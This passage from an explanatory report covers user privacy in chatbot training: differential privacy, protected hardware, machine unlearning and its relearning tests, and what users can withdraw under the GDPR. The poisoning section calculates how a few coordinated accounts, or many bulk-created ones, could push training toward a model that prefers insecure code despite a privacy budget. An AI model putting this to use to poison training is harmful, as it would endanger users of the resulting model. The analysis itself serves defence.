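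The system also controls which programs may use the data. A phone encrypts its data and ties them to a published list of permitted programs. A key service releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and the keys expire. The service runs on protected hardware that hides data from the machine's operator. These controls come closer to enforcing purpose limitation technically than the purpose labels of Byun and colleagues, because an engineer cannot gain access by stating a false purpose. Outsiders can inspect the list, but they must trust the hardware, which has known weaknesses. The controls apply only to the data and do not restrict what Google later does with the finished model.

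So far, Daly and colleagues have trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, while chatbots have billions. Google has also used protected hardware to analyze conversations with AI without training on them. Slides that USENIX published in 2026 describe a system in which a language model sorts transcripts into topics and an analyst sees only noisy counts. The system has a per-user budget of 1 for discovering the topics. A provider could use such a system to learn that many people want help writing to their employers, without training its chatbot on their letters.

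### The cost for language models

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy budget of $\varepsilon \le 2$ with $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$, and tests that detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model but none in VaultGemma. The budget protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. A long document can span several sequences, and repeated copies count separately.

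VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models did five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 for GPT-2, from 2019. It also needed batches of about 518,000 sequences. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement explains that the noise makes training less stable and requires larger batches and more computation.

VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy, tended to state falsehoods where it had failed to learn the facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims automatically. On scientific subjects, the checks supported 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 percent of Gemma 3's. The two models had different training data, but a non-private model trained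 on VaultGemma's data, with twice as many parameters, scored about the same as Gemma 3.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. Such a limit could help protect the letter writer, whose diagnosis is a fact that only she supplies, but it could also prevent a model from learning about rare diseases from a few reliable documents.

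General skills survive differentially private training better than isolated facts do. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, reports that differentially private fine-tuning comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With $\varepsilon = 8$ per problem, the model kept 85 to 90 percent of the usual gain on two mathematics tests, but only 45 percent on common-sense questions. The extra noise needed for $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered the score on one of the mathematics tests by at most 1.2 points. A program checked the answers, so the experiment offers little evidence about learning from users' ratings, which are noisy and inconsistent. But a habit like putting the request in the first paragraph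 of a letter resembles a general skill more than an isolated fact, and many users could teach it together.

### Purpose and poisoning under a privacy budget

Differential privacy limits how much a model learns from each person, whatever the subject. Suppose a provider used thousands of letters to train a tool that predicts sick leave for employers. With a per-user budget of 1, nobody could tell from the tool whether a particular woman's letter was among them. But the tool would still work, because the pattern comes from many letters, and employers could use it against her. A letter-drafting tool trained with the same budget would meet the same guarantee, so a purpose limit has to come from elsewhere, such as Gboard's list of permitted programs.

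The same mathematics limits what an attacker can achieve by poisoning. If the budget applies per user, one account can multiply the probability of any training result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from $\delta$. For $k$ coordinated accounts, Zhao and colleagues give the general bound:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

Suppose that, without an attack, training has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a model that prefers insecure code. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one hostile account could raise this to at most 0.27 percent, and five accounts to at most 15 percent. With seven accounts, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a single account is enough to push the bound past 100 percent.

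Differential privacy defends well against one persistent troll but poorly against an organised group. Its guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who evades a limit of five ratings per account by opening 50 accounts. The attack could still fail, because clipping and noise weaken every account's contribution, but a provider would also need to make accounts hard to create in bulk.

### Retraining without the deleted data

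The surest way to remove the letter from a model is to train a new model without it. Retraining a large chatbot for every request is far too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to retrain less.

The best-known method, SISA, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Each model is trained on its part in slices, with checkpoints saved along the way. If the woman withdraws her letter, the provider goes back to the last checkpoint before the letter and retrains that one model from there. With 20 equal parts, a single request requires retraining on at most 5 percent of the data. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, and 100 requests spread at random would probably affect all 20 parts. Running 20 chatbots to produce every answer would also be expensive. FlexOlmo's removable experts are a more practical version of the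 idea for language models.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that developers must plan for such methods before training and cannot apply them afterwards to a model trained in the ordinary way.

The provider also has to find the data. This should be easier for chats than for text from the web, because chats belong to accounts. But some privacy measures remove the link between a chat and its account. Once Anthropic has removed the user's ID from the woman's feedback, for example, it may be unable to find her rated letter. Other people's chats may also mention her illness, and deleting her account would not remove those.

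Honouring one person's deletion request can weaken the privacy of people whose data remains, even if the model is perfectly retrained without the deleted data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, any deletion method that matches perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all the training data. The result does not cover every kind of model.

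### Approximate unlearning and its tests

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead of retraining it. A simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less probable. Other methods train the model to give a different answer, such as "I don't know", or disturb its internal activations when the subject comes up. Most methods also train the model on other data to protect its remaining abilities.

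Researchers test the result in several ways:

- They ask about the removed material, often in new words, to see whether the model still knows it.
- They ask about other subjects to see whether the method has done damage.
- They try to infer whether the removed data were part of the training set.
- They fine-tune the model again, which is called a relearning attack, and see how quickly the knowledge returns.

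The ideal comparison is a model that never saw the data. That model would still know some of what the letter contains, such as how to ask for different hours, because it would have learned this from thousands of similar letters. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that existing methods depart from this original definition of unlearning when similar examples remain in the training data, as they nearly always would with chats.

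Relearning tests, which fine-tune a model again on the removed material, have given discouraging results for most unlearning methods. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Both methods did worse after relearning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three common methods quickly recovered the supposedly removed material, while a newer method resisted relearning better but fell short of full retraining.

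Any model can learn a fact if someone teaches it again, so these attacks matter mainly when knowledge returns faster than a fresh model would acquire it. Training on harmless text can also bring the knowledge back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this to syntax, which suggests that new text need only resemble the removed text in form. That would be a serious problem for a provider that keeps training on user data, because it might remove the letter and then restore what the model learned from it by training on other people's letters to their employers.

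*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why models can relearn removed data. Existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, which later training easily restores. A method that targets the minor directions resisted relearning better.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. After 400 steps of its method, JensUn, the model answered only 3 percent of questions about the removed facts correctly, even after further fine-tuning on unrelated data or on facts it was meant to keep. The quality of its other answers hardly changed. In a stronger attack, which retrained the model on some of the removed topics, accuracy on the others rose to 5 percent after 200 steps and 15 percent after 1,000. Unlearning can evidently survive some later training, but these benchmarks contain short, clearly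 defined facts. It is harder to specify and remove the user data in a conversation that mixes a diagnosis with a request and a rating.

### Can unlearning do what the law asks?

Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot do what law and policy require, however much the methods improve. They distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which stops a model from producing certain outputs. People often treat the two as interchangeable, but neither guarantees the other. A filter that blocks the woman's name leaves her letter's influence in the weights. A model retrained without her letter could still infer her illness if a user described her sleep and her shifts, because it has learned from data about similar people.

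They add that controlling a model's outputs does not control what people do with them, and that removing one thing from a model often damages others. The first point matters most for purpose limitation, because removing every trace of the letter writer would not stop her employer from using the chatbot to rank requests for different hours.

One reply is that the law requires less than critics suppose. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that anonymising personal data already satisfies the right to erasure, so a provider need not remove the data's influence on the model. The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymous models gives this some support, but a model has to pass that test, and removing names may not be enough. Differential privacy supports a stronger version of this argument, since a small per-user privacy budget leaves little for deletion to remove.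 This addresses concerns about exposure, but not the objection of users who do not want to contribute to the model at all.

The law can also require suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide search results in the relevant countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. They accept that courts might judge such measures by whether a provider made a reasonable effort. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, are more hopeful about unlearning, which they think could help providers comply with the EU's AI Act if researchers close the technical gaps and policymakers clear up the legal ambiguities.

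The critics are right that unlearning cannot govern a model's general behaviour, but their argument is weaker when one user asks to have her chats removed because she no longer consents. They concede that removal might be enough by itself in such a case, even if the model can still produce similar text. The main obstacles there are cost and the difficulty of finding the data, and better engineering could reduce both.

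### What a user can withdraw today

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent stops future processing but does not make earlier processing unlawful. If the provider relies on legitimate interest instead, the user has a right to object. The practical effect of either step depends on where the data went.

| Route of learning | What the user can obtain | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Its effect on the model stops when the session ends | The stored transcript |
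| Stored chat | Deletion, usually within about 30 days | De-identified copies, and chats kept for legal or security reasons |
| Memory store | Deletion of the saved memory | The chat, file or connected app it came from |
| Private adapter | Deletion of the adapter, where a provider uses one | Components shared with other users, and the chat logs used to train it |
| Rating | At most, exclusion from later training, if the provider can still find it | The reward model, and chatbots trained with it |
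| Chat used to train shared weights | Exclusion from future training | Its influence on models already trained |
| Keyboard model trained with differential privacy | An end to further contributions | An influence that the privacy budget limits |

None of the large chatbot providers' policies described earlier offers to remove one person's influence from a trained model. In practice, that influence disappears when the provider retires the model and trains its successor from scratch without that person's chats. If the successor starts from the old weights, the influence can persist, and a provider that updates its model every few hours may not train from scratch for a long time. To work out how long their data will affect a provider's models, users would need to know when the provider will next train from scratch, as well as when it deletes their chats.
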